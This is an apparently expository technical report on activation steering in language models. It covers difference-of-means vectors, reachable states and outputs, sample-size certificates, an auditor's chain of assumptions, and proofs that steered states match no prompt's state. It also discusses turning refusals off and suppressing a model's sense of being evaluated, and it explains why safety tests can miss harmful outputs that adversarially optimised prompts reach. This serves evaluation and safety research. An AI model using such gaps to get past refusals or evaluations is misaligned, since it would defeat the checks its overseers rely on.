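# What activation steering can reach in a language model, and whether internal controls can certify its outputs

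## What steering does, and what "reachable" and "certify" mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have used steering to make models more honest, turn refusals on or off, and change the tone or topic of an answer. Safety researchers also use it to test models, for instance by suppressing a model's internal representation of being evaluated and then checking whether its behaviour gets worse.

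If an edit brings out a dangerous behaviour in a test like that, it doesn't follow that a user could bring it out too. Nor does it follow that the model is safe to release if no edit brings the behaviour out. Both inferences go from a modified model in a laboratory to an unmodified one in public use, so they need further premises. Finding those premises takes some knowledge of what a steering edit changes.

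### From a prompt to the next word

The models in this report are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary). A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer combines the vector there with information from earlier positions and adds the result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model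 in which each activation holds 1,600 numbers.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) write the computation at a chosen layer as r_i = F(r_<i, s_i; Θ), where r_i is the activation at position i, s_i is the token there, r_<i is the activations at all earlier positions, and Θ is all the model's weights. Because r_i depends on r_<i, an edited activation becomes part of the history from which the model computes everything after it.

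### Where steering vectors come from

The term goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze the weights of a small version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model produce one chosen sentence when added to its hidden states. In the middle of the network, the search worked almost perfectly for sentences of up to 128 tokens, with outputs scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a target text. The BLEU score was only 34 when they added the vector at the embedding stage, before the first layer, and 7 when they added it just before the model computes its output scores.

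Turner and colleagues used subtraction instead of a search. They ran the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model processed unrelated text. With a vector for weddings, at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave this kind of work the broader name in the paper's title. Representation engineering studies activation vectors rather than single neurons or circuits. It consists of reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes it. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction good for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. A later survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges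 of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, also places identification before control, and includes edits to the weights as well as to activations.

Most studies now compute a steering vector by averaging over many examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions, drawn mainly from Anthropic's existing evaluation datasets, in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, recorded the activation at the letter, and took the average difference. Because the two prompts differ only in that letter, most of what they share cancels out. The result is the difference-of-means vector, v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), where h⁺ are the activations with the behaviour and h⁻ those without it.

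### Two edits, with numbers

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two examples with the behaviour give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two without it give (1, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (3, 4).

Addition changes an activation h to

h' = h + λv,

where the multiplier λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes away from the behaviour. For h = (2, 1) and λ = 1 the result is (5, 5). With λ = −1 it is (−1, −3).

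Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction. It needs a vector of length one, so divide v by its length, 5, to get u = (0.6, 0.8). Then

h' = h − (h·u)u,

where h·u, the dot product, measures how far h extends along u. For h = (2, 1) that is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has a dot product of zero with u.

Addition preserves the differences between inputs along u, while ablation removes them. A second activation, (5, 5), already extends 7 units along u. Adding v moves the first activation from 2 to 7 and the second from 7 to 12, so they stay 5 units apart along u. Ablation sends both to (0.8, −0.6). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a limitation of addition, which is that it adds the same vector however much of the behaviour the model already shows, so λ alone may not determine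 how much the model shows afterwards.

Measured effects are less regular than the arithmetic suggests. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at layer 13 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured the probability it gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to itself, the probability rose from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at λ = 1 and fell to 0.45 at λ = −1. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 at λ = −1, but it also fell to 0.60 at λ = 1, so steering towards sycophancy made the model slightly less sycophantic on that test.

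### Three things "reachable" can mean

A prompt-reachable state is an activation that some prompt produces in the unmodified model. Because the vocabulary is finite and prompt length is limited, there are finitely many prompts, so the prompt-reachable states at any one layer form an enormous but finite set of points. The activation space is continuous, so prompts can reach almost none of it.

A steering-reachable state is an activation that a specified intervention can produce. The set of reachable states depends on the layers, directions, strengths and prompts specified. If the experimenter may add any vector, every state is reachable, because adding h* − h to an activation h produces the target h*. Subramani and colleagues came close to this freedom by fitting a separate vector to each sentence. A claim that steering can reach a state is therefore informative only if it specifies the allowed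 interventions.

Most experiments allow far less. For a given prompt, they fix the layer, position and vector and vary only λ, so the reachable states h + λv form a straight line. In the two-number example, the line through (2, 1) in the direction (3, 4) never reaches the neighbouring point (2, 2). In GPT-2-XL, the state has 1,600 dimensions, and steering leaves the components in the 1,599 directions perpendicular to v unchanged. A hundred prompts give a hundred parallel lines. Ablation reaches a single point on each line, because removing the component along u amounts to choosing a particular λ for that input (−0.4 in the example).

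A sweep also tests only some points on its line. To find the best layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, but only with multipliers of −1 and 1. The line is straight only where the edit is made, because later layers bend it and the effects of an edit repeated at every token compound through the preceding tokens. Even so, if the model always picks its top-scoring token, the multiplier alone still determines the whole run, so varying it produces a one-parameter family of behaviours.

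The third set concerns the text that comes out. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow their definition from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs govern a system. Given a starting prompt x₀ and a set U of permitted controls, the reachable outputs after t turns are

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some sequence of t controls from U leads from x₀ to y}.

Here y is a measurement of the text, such as its length or whether a classifier labels it toxic. The controls may be further prompts or steering edits, though most of Cheng and colleagues' work concerns prompts.

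Different activations can lead to the same kind of answer, so neither set of internal states determines the set of outputs. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state. A prompt can still produce the same behaviour through different activations, and they found prompts that did. However, a successful edit does not imply that such a prompt exists.

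### Showing that something can happen, and showing that it cannot

An elicitation claim is that some input or intervention produces a behaviour, and one example proves it. A suppression claim is that no input in a stated set produces the behaviour, and examples alone prove it only if they cover the whole set.

Evaluators can never try more than a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds by trying inputs is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

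Steering results fit this division awkwardly. When an edit makes a model comply with a harmful request, the experimenter has proved an elicitation claim about the edited model. Anyone with the weights can repeat the edit, so it is a real risk for openly released models. If the public can reach a model only through a text box, the claim still requires a prompt that produces the behaviour. When an edit fails to produce the behaviour, that result applies only to the settings the experimenter tried.

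The usual practice of reporting the best score widens the gap. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched over layers and strengths and kept the best score for each way of building a vector. That is reasonable for elicitation, which only needs one setting that works. But someone relying on steering to prevent a behaviour needs the failure rate at the setting they will run, measured on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

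### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate is an argument that bounds some property of the outputs over a stated set or distribution of inputs, with its assumptions named. Cheng and colleagues supply a compact example. Sort the possible outputs into N categories, choose a probability p below which an output counts as negligible, and choose an acceptable chance δ that the estimate is wrong. If the number m of independent samples satisfies

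m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the samples include every category whose probability is p or more.

For two categories, toxic and non-toxic, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 368. If none of the 368 samples is toxic, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a toxic answer is below 1%, provided that the starting prompt and the way of drawing the controls stay the same. This argument is convenient because it requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. But a rate just under 1% still allows almost 10,000 toxic answers in a million conversations. Attackers also don't draw prompts at random, so a bound on the average rate does not show that toxic answers are suppressed for every prompt.

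Other methods offer a guarantee about the model's activations, which they keep within a region that a linear approximation marks as safe. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes earlier controllers of this type as offering formal assurances about the path the activations take. A bound on activations certifies outputs only if activations in that region are also shown to lead to acceptable text.

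### The auditor's chain

Suppose an auditor has a vector that pushes a model towards refusing harmful requests. She adds it at layer 13 with strengths 0.5, 1 and 2, tries 500 prompts at each strength, and sees no harmful answers. To conclude that the unedited model will give no harmful answers in public use, she would need every step below.

| Step in the argument | Extra assumption it needs |
|---|---|
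| From recorded answers to "no harmful answers at these settings on these prompts" | The scoring caught every harmful answer, and one sampled answer per prompt speaks for the others |
| From three strengths to every strength between 0.5 and 2 | No bad region lies between the tested points |
| From layer 13 to other layers | The edit has a comparable effect elsewhere |
| From this vector to the concept of refusal | The vector captures the concept and little besides |
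| From 500 prompts to the population behind them | The prompts are independent random draws, and some stated rate of rare failures is acceptable |
| From that population to all deployment inputs | Users send the same sort of prompt, and nobody hunts for one that fails |
| From the edited model to the unedited one | The edited states stand in for states that deployment inputs produce |

If she instead ships the model with the edit running at one tested setting, she can drop the steps about strengths, layers, the concept and the unedited model, because her claim concerns only the product she tested. She still has to defend the scoring, the sampling and the match between the test prompts and those in deployment.

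Several of these assumptions may not hold. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering's effect differed clearly between layers. It was strongest at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. How well a vector captures its concept may also depend on where its activations come from. Ye and colleagues held the intervention method fixed and changed only the text and token positions from which they collected activations. Average success across three models ranged from about 48%, for activations read at the end of a prompt just before the answer, down to about 20%, for activations averaged over the answer alone. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from the same samples with different prompt formats. The cosine similarity between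 these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, so two vectors both labeled "refusal" may point in very different directions.

Across 36 datasets and one Llama 2 chat model, Braun and colleagues found that steering helped on average but moved the model away from the answer they wanted to favour in roughly a third of samples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset, so an auditor who reports only the mean shift could miss that her control backfires on half of some class of requests. Steering may also be less reliable in deployment, where prompts may differ in kind from the test prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier studies that steering varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and can weaken under reasonable shifts in the data.

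## Measuring which outputs a control can reach

A few outputs are unreachable by any prompt or steering vector because of how a language model turns its last activation into a choice of token. They show what a proof of unreachability looks like.

### Tokens that can never rank first

After its last layer, a transformer scores each token i by taking the dot product w_i·x of a stored output vector w_i and the final activation x. Some models add a constant b_i, called the bias, to this score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, but x has only hundreds or thousands of numbers, so x can't produce every possible ranking of the tokens.

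In the simplest case, x is a single number and three tokens have output weights −1, 0 and 1, so their scores are −x, 0 and x. The third token scores highest when x is positive, and the first scores highest when x is negative. All three tie at x = 0, so no value of x gives the second token a higher score than both of the others.

In higher dimensions too, a token can never outscore all the others if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of their vectors, the smallest convex shape containing them. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of the other vectors, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable.

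This suppression claim doesn't need to be tested on inputs, because prompts and steering vectors can affect the scores only through x, and no x ranks the middle token above both others. But the claim covers only which token ranks first. At x = 0 the middle token still has a probability of one third, so a model that samples from its probabilities, instead of always taking the top token, will sometimes write it. Adding a bias of 1 to the middle token also changes the result. The scores become −x, 1 and x, and the middle token ranks first whenever x is between −1 and 1. Whether it ever does so then depends on whether the earlier layers can produce an x in that interval.

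To find out how often this matters, Grivas and colleagues searched the vocabularies of 150 public models. A token t can rank first if some x satisfies

(w_i − w_t)·x + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every rival token i.

Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, either finds such an x or proves that none exists. It was too slow to run on every token, so they first ran a quick search that settled most cases and used linear programming only for the rest. They also limited each component of x to between −100 and 100, because real activations aren't arbitrarily large.

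None of the seven language models, including GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family of 32. For that family, the search covered only target-language tokens without digits or punctuation. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and encoding artifacts. Only two were recognisable word stems, and the models could spell those words in other ways. High dimension seems to protect most models. With 10,000 randomly drawn output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions.

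An Alignment Forum post, *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens*, contradicts the GPT-2 result. It reports that in all four sizes of GPT-2, some tokens the model has trouble writing are not maximal along any direction. Its author has since announced corrections. The count by Grivas and colleagues is easier to trust, because their method counts a token as reachable only after finding an x at which that token ranks first, and anyone with the weights can check that x.

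Later work has changed who can look for these tokens more than it has changed estimates of how many there are. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that a customer can identify them from a model's outputs, without seeing the output vectors. Grivas (2024) returned to the problem in a thesis, *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* gives bounds under which even a randomly initialised output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top-ranked tokens.

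The one limit that holds for all controls excludes very little. Even where it applies, it rules out only a token, and the same dangerous answer can be written in many ways. Finding stronger limits requires studying what particular controls do.

### Prompts as control inputs

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked in *Taming AI Bots* (May 2023) whether a user could bring a chatbot to any "state of mind" by choosing the right prompts. They defined a meaning as a class of sentences that a given function treats as equivalent, and argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability. Their definition of controllability was stricter, requiring that states can be reached almost certainly. They argued that a chatbot is also controllable in this sense, as long as its states are restricted to meaningful sentences.

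If that's right, a skilled adversary can steer the chatbot anywhere. Soatto and colleagues thought designers could respond by shaping the sampling process to avoid undesirable regions, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. Later controllers try to enforce such constraints inside the model. Soatto and colleagues derived their conclusion from assumptions about what a well-trained model is like, and they call the work a provisional first attempt.

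The restriction to meaningful sentences is a problem for safety, because the prompts that optimisation algorithms find are often gibberish. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped it in *What's the Magic Word?*, the first control-theoretic treatment of prompting to allow arbitrary token strings. They start with an imposed text x₀ and place a control prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable output set R^k(x₀) contains every output y that the model can be made to write immediately after x₀ by some such prompt. Writing the answer into the text directly doesn't count. They assume that the model always picks its top-scoring token, so chance doesn't affect which outputs are reachable.

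Full controllability would mean that every output is reachable from every starting text, which nobody can check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore propose a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable if

Pr{y ∉ R^k(x₀)} ≤ ε,

that is, if at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs are out of reach of prompts of k tokens or fewer.

Their one result that bounds the reachable set from outside concerns a single attention head. A transformer uses attention to move information between token positions. At each position, the head computes a matching score with every position it can read, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors called values. If the control tokens receive a share w of the weight, the output is (1 − w)a + wc, where a is the weighted average of the values over the fixed text and c is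 the weighted average over the control tokens.

The singular values of the head's weight matrices measure how far each matrix can stretch a vector. If the input vectors have limited length, these values limit both w and the length of c. Suppose, for example, that a = 10, w is at most 0.5 and c lies between −2 and 2. The head's output must then lie between 4 and 10 for any choice of control tokens. Bhargava and colleagues prove a similar bound that any reachable output of the head must satisfy. Their bound doesn't extend to a full model, where many heads and layers act in sequence.

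For full models (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b), they searched for prompts instead. They took starting texts from Wikipedia articles and used a gradient-guided optimiser that repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt to make a chosen token the model's top prediction. With at most 10 prompt tokens, the token that really came next in the article was reachable more than 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the top prediction.

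These figures are lower bounds, since the optimiser may have missed prompts that would reach the remaining tokens. They also cover only a single next token, and making a model begin a sentence a certain way is much easier than controlling a whole answer. The finding about unlikely tokens matters more for an auditor, because someone who can choose the preceding text may still be able to produce an output that has a very low probability on ordinary text.

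### Estimating a controllable set from samples

Cheng and colleagues measure properties of whole answers, such as length or formality, with an error bound. They start from three premises that they find implicit in most work on controlling generative models. The first, reachability, is that some permitted control produces the desired output from a given starting prompt. The second, universal controllability, is that this holds for every starting prompt. The third, calibration, is that the output follows the control, so a request for a five-word answer yields five words and a request for six yields six. A model that can produce every length from every prompt, but rarely the length the user asked for, satisfies the first two premises but not the third.

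Their test of a model's formality shows how the method works. A classifier scores a text's formality from 0 to 1, and they accept an error of γ = 0.1. Because the scores are continuous, they divide the range into ten bins of width 0.1. For one conversation opening, they draw a target formality at random, ask the model for a text with that score, and let the dialogue run for several turns. After each turn, an automatic reply gives the model its score and indicates whether the text was too formal or too informal. They record the final score, repeat the process with new targets, and note which bins the final scores fall into. Their sample-size formula, with N = 10 bins, gives the number of dialogues needed.

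That yields the reachable set for one opening. To estimate controllability, they draw k openings at random, find the reachable set for each, and keep only the values that appear in all of them. The target of the estimate is the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. The number of openings must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how far the estimate may wrongly include values and δ_C is part of the allowed chance of failure. With α = 0.1 and both other quantities at 0.05, this gives 57 openings.

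The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, where δ_R is the chance of error in each of the k reachable sets. If each of the 57 sets were only 95% reliable, the overall confidence would be about 5%. With δ_R = 0.001, it rises to about 90%. Every reachable set therefore needs many samples. To get 95% confidence in the formality test, Cheng and colleagues used 12,444 dialogues, 204 for each of 61 openings.

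The bounds assume that the measurement has finitely many bins and that the samples are independent draws from fixed distributions of openings and requests. They hold for both random and deterministic models, and they don't require similar prompts to lead to similar answers. If the distribution of openings or requests changes, or the measuring tool does, the guarantee no longer holds. The number of samples needed grows slightly faster than the number of bins, so fine measurements of several properties at once soon become impractical. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues recommend coarse categories, such as safe and unsafe.

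Keeping only the values common to all openings is also stricter than the definition of the α-controllable set, so the estimate may omit values that are controllable in most conversations. Suppose 95% of openings can reach some value. The value belongs to the α-controllable set at α = 0.1, but its chance of remaining after all 61 comparisons is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4%. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, but this can be true only for values that practically every opening reaches.

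When the first request contained no examples, none of three small language models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) reached the whole formality range within five turns, and all three tended towards formal text. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. The feedback often made models overshoot, even though it included both the target and their last score. Gemma3-4B did far better when asked for an odd or even number, or for a string of a given length, following these requests almost perfectly.

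In tests of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, the larger models reached more of the formality range. But even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

None of these experiments used steering vectors, but an auditor could run the same procedure with a steering strength in place of a request. The resulting guarantee would hold for the vector, layer and distribution of strengths the auditor tested.

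A controllable set contains the outputs a user can obtain from nearly every opening, while an auditor needs to know what anyone can obtain from at least one opening, which is the union of the reachable sets rather than their overlap. Cheng and colleagues' method also ignores any output that random requests produce with probability below the threshold p. A random sample would almost never include a ten-token prompt that only an optimiser would find, so an output that Bhargava and colleagues count as reachable could be missing from Cheng and colleagues' estimate, even though both results are correct under their own definitions.

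### Prompts and steering vectors on the same tasks

In October 2026, Cai, Hu and colleagues published *RealControlBench*, a set of tests that compares prompting and steering. They used three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and several ways of building a steering vector. One test asks for answers that obey a simple rule, such as using only lowercase letters, containing no commas or ending with the sentence "Hope this helps!". The prompted model is given the rule, while the steered model is given only the question and an edit to its activations that has to supply the rule. The researchers extract that edit from the difference between prompts with and without the rule. In a second test, the model carries out tasks with software tools over several turns.

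| Test | Model | No control | Prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a rule | Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |
| Tool use over several turns | Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

On the first test, prompts won by more than 50 percentage points on every model. No steering method produced the fixed closing sentence, although prompts could. Steering did better on tool use, but with 600 conversations per model, its lead on Gemma was one conversation. The last column is also biased toward steering because it reports the best of several steering methods, chosen after the results were known.

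Steering could also make the model worse at the task. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama's mathematical reasoning, the strongest steering method cut its length by 22.8% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

These numbers suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume prompts will fail just because a steering vector did. But they come from particular vectors, and better ones might do more. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues work out what the best possible vector could do.

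### The prompt-envelope theorem

Let s be the activation at one layer and token position for a fixed prompt, and let g(s) be a smooth score for the target behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. The gradient ∇g(s) points in the direction in which g rises fastest. The allowed displacements δ of the activation have length at most B and, to first order, leave the model's usefulness on its task unchanged. Let P∇g be the projection of the gradient onto the directions that preserve usefulness in this sense, and let H be the length of that projection.

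Cai and colleagues suppose that a prompt's effect on g is the same as the effect of some displacement δ that meets both conditions. The gain in g is then approximately ∇g·δ, and

∇g·δ ≤ B·H.

B·H is called the prompt envelope. The inequality holds for any permitted displacement, whatever causes it. A steering vector can reach the limit because the experimenter can choose a displacement of length B in the direction of P∇g.

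For example, let the gradient be (3, 4), and suppose usefulness depends only on the second number, so permitted displacements change only the first. The usable part of the gradient is then (3, 0), and H = 3. With a budget of B = 0.5, the envelope is 1.5. The steering vector (0.5, 0) attains it, while a prompt equivalent to the displacement (0.3, 0) gains 0.9.

These gains are approximate because g is curved. If M is the largest curvature of g within distance B of s, the best steering vector's gain is at least the prompt's gain minus M·B². With M = 1 in the example, M·B² is 0.25.

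An auditor can use this argument to infer limits on prompts from a steering test. If the best permitted edit hardly moves the score, then no prompt that satisfies the theorem's conditions can move it much either. That would be a suppression claim about prompts based on a test inside the model. But the theorem doesn't let an auditor infer from a successful edit that some prompt would have the same effect. It proves that steering attains the envelope but doesn't show that any prompt does, and whether a prompt can exactly reproduce a steered state is a separate question.

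### Where the theorem stops working

The guarantee weakens quickly as displacements grow, because the envelope grows in proportion to B while the error from curvature grows with B². In the example with M = 1, a budget of 5 gives an envelope of 15 but an error of up to 12.5 in either direction. The best steering vector is guaranteed to gain only 2.5, while a prompt could gain as much as 27.5. At a budget of 6, the guaranteed gain from steering is zero. M must also bound the curvature throughout the region, which measurements at a few points can't establish.

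Even if the displacements are small, the theorem doesn't cover a prompt that works through other parts of the model. A prompt adds tokens that every later layer can read through attention. To make this possible, the model caches each token's keys, which determine matching scores, and values, which attention averages. A prompt changes the cached entries for earlier tokens, which an edit to the current token's activation can't do, and the theorem doesn't count the effect of that change.

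Cai and colleagues add a second result that does count it. Suppose the model runs with the extra prompt, and let D_k be the change in the final score that comes from letting layer k read the prompted context instead of the original one. Experimenters can measure D_k by running the model with the prompted context up to a given layer and the original context after it. The prompt's total gain is the gain from its local displacement plus the sum of the D_k. If that displacement already points in the best direction, and if

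ΣD_k ≥ M²B³ / (2H),

then no permitted edit of the same size at that one place can beat the prompt. With B = 0.5, M = 1 and H = 3, the right-hand side is about 0.02, compared with an envelope of 1.5. So even a slight benefit from the changed context is enough for the prompt to match or beat the best local edit.

But the D_k can be negative, so access to more layers doesn't guarantee an advantage. The result also covers only one edit at one layer and one token, whereas the steering in the benchmark continues as the model writes. Cai and colleagues therefore present it as a possible mechanism, not a validated explanation of why prompts did so much better on their tests. Both results also let the best direction change with the context, while a steering vector is normally the same for every prompt.

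An auditor therefore can't conclude from a failed steering test that no dangerous prompt exists unless she shows that every prompt of concern acts like a small displacement at the place she edited. Few prompts are likely to act this way, since they ordinarily work by giving later layers new text to process.

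## A proof that steered states match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues prove that, for the usual kind of steering, there is almost certainly no prompt that puts the unmodified model in the same internal state as the edit. An auditor therefore can't count on finding such a prompt to show that a steering result applies to the unmodified model. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful edit is no evidence that users could get the same behaviour with text. That is reasonable, but they sometimes word it more strongly, as if no prompt could produce the behaviour at all.

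### Twelve points in a plane

A toy model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, accept prompts of one or two tokens, and have activations of two numbers each. It would have three one-token prompts and nine two-token prompts, so the last-token activations at any one layer would make up at most 12 points in a plane. If the prompt "a" gives the point (1, 2) and "bb" gives (4, 6), then adding the steering vector (3, 4) to the activation for "a" gives exactly the point for "bb". Adding (3, 4.001) instead gives (4, 6.001), which misses that point by 0.001.

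A steered point can coincide with another prompt's point only if the steering vector equals the difference between two of the 12 points. There are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, so at most 132 nonzero vectors in the plane can cause a collision. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them, so in mathematical terms a collision "almost surely" doesn't happen.

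The same reasoning works for real models. Even with no limit on length, the possible prompts are countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The states they produce are therefore countable too, and a countable set of points has no volume in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes".

Counting alone doesn't rule out a collision, because researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations instead of drawing them at random. In the example, subtracting the activation for "a" from the activation for "bb" gives (3, 4), and adding that vector to the activation for "a" gives the activation for "bb".

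### Why two prompts almost never share a state

To deal with such vectors, Mishra and colleagues build on a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that the map from prompts to last-token activations is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations. This is surprising because some parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales every activation to a standard size, so doubling an activation barely changes the result.

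The proof fixes two different prompts, s and s', and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their last-token activations, which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ₁ − θ₂² is zero along a curve in the plane, and a curve has no area.

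To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can give those tokens different stored vectors and switch off all the layers, so that the last activation is the stored vector for the last token. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position. Randomly drawn initial weights then avoid a collision with probability one. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs and a finite union of sets of zero volume has zero volume.

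Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and it can't send a region of possible weights with volume into a set with none. The probability is over random initial weights, so someone who sets the weights by hand can still easily create a collision by giving two tokens the same stored vector.

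Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

If every prompt produces different activations, one can recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the activations at every position in one layer and recovers the tokens from left to right. Suppose the hidden prompt is "ab" in the three-token vocabulary. SipIt compares the first activation with those for a, b and c, and only a matches. It then compares the second activation with those that aa, ab and ac produce at that position, and finds that the second token is b. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SipIt needs at most T × V trials, whereas trying every whole prompt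 would take V^T. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

### From random vectors to ones built to collide

Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding the same vector v to the activation at every token position. Let r̃_i be the steered activation at position i of one prompt, and r'_k the ordinary activation at position k of another. They study

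g = ‖r'_k − r̃_i‖²,

which is zero when the steered state matches the other prompt's state.

If v is random, g is a real-analytic function of the weights and v together. At v = 0 there is no steering, so g reduces to h, which is not identically zero. Collisions therefore occur only on a set of zero volume, which a random vector almost surely avoids.

A difference-of-means vector is a fixed function of the weights, so g depends on the weights alone. Mishra and colleagues again need one choice of weights for which g is not zero, and they construct one for each way the two prompts can differ. The theorem requires at least two examples on each side of the contrast, which excludes single-pair contrasts like "bb" minus "a". Turner and colleagues built their "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair, and adding it to the prompt "Hate" would reproduce the matching activation for "Love".

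The theorem also assumes that the contrast prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical datasets. Taken literally, the second condition fails for chat models, because every prompt is wrapped in the same formatting tokens. The gap looks repairable, since in the simplest of their constructions a token that ends every prompt on both sides contributes equally to both means and cancels out.

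The last theorem concerns a vector chosen to force a match at one position, like (3, 4) in the example. For the match to continue at the next token, the two activations would have to differ by exactly (3, 4) again, and almost surely they don't. But an experimenter who can use a new vector at each position can add whatever difference is needed, and so match a prompt for as long as she likes. The theorem therefore applies only to steering with a constant vector.

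The proof doesn't cover directional ablation either. The same kind of argument should work there, because every ablated activation has a dot product of exactly zero with the chosen direction, and an ordinary activation almost never would.

### The holes come from the tokens

If users could feed the model arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, they could reach the states that no prompt produces. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a transformer with continuous inputs is almost always surjective, meaning that for any given state, some input produces it.

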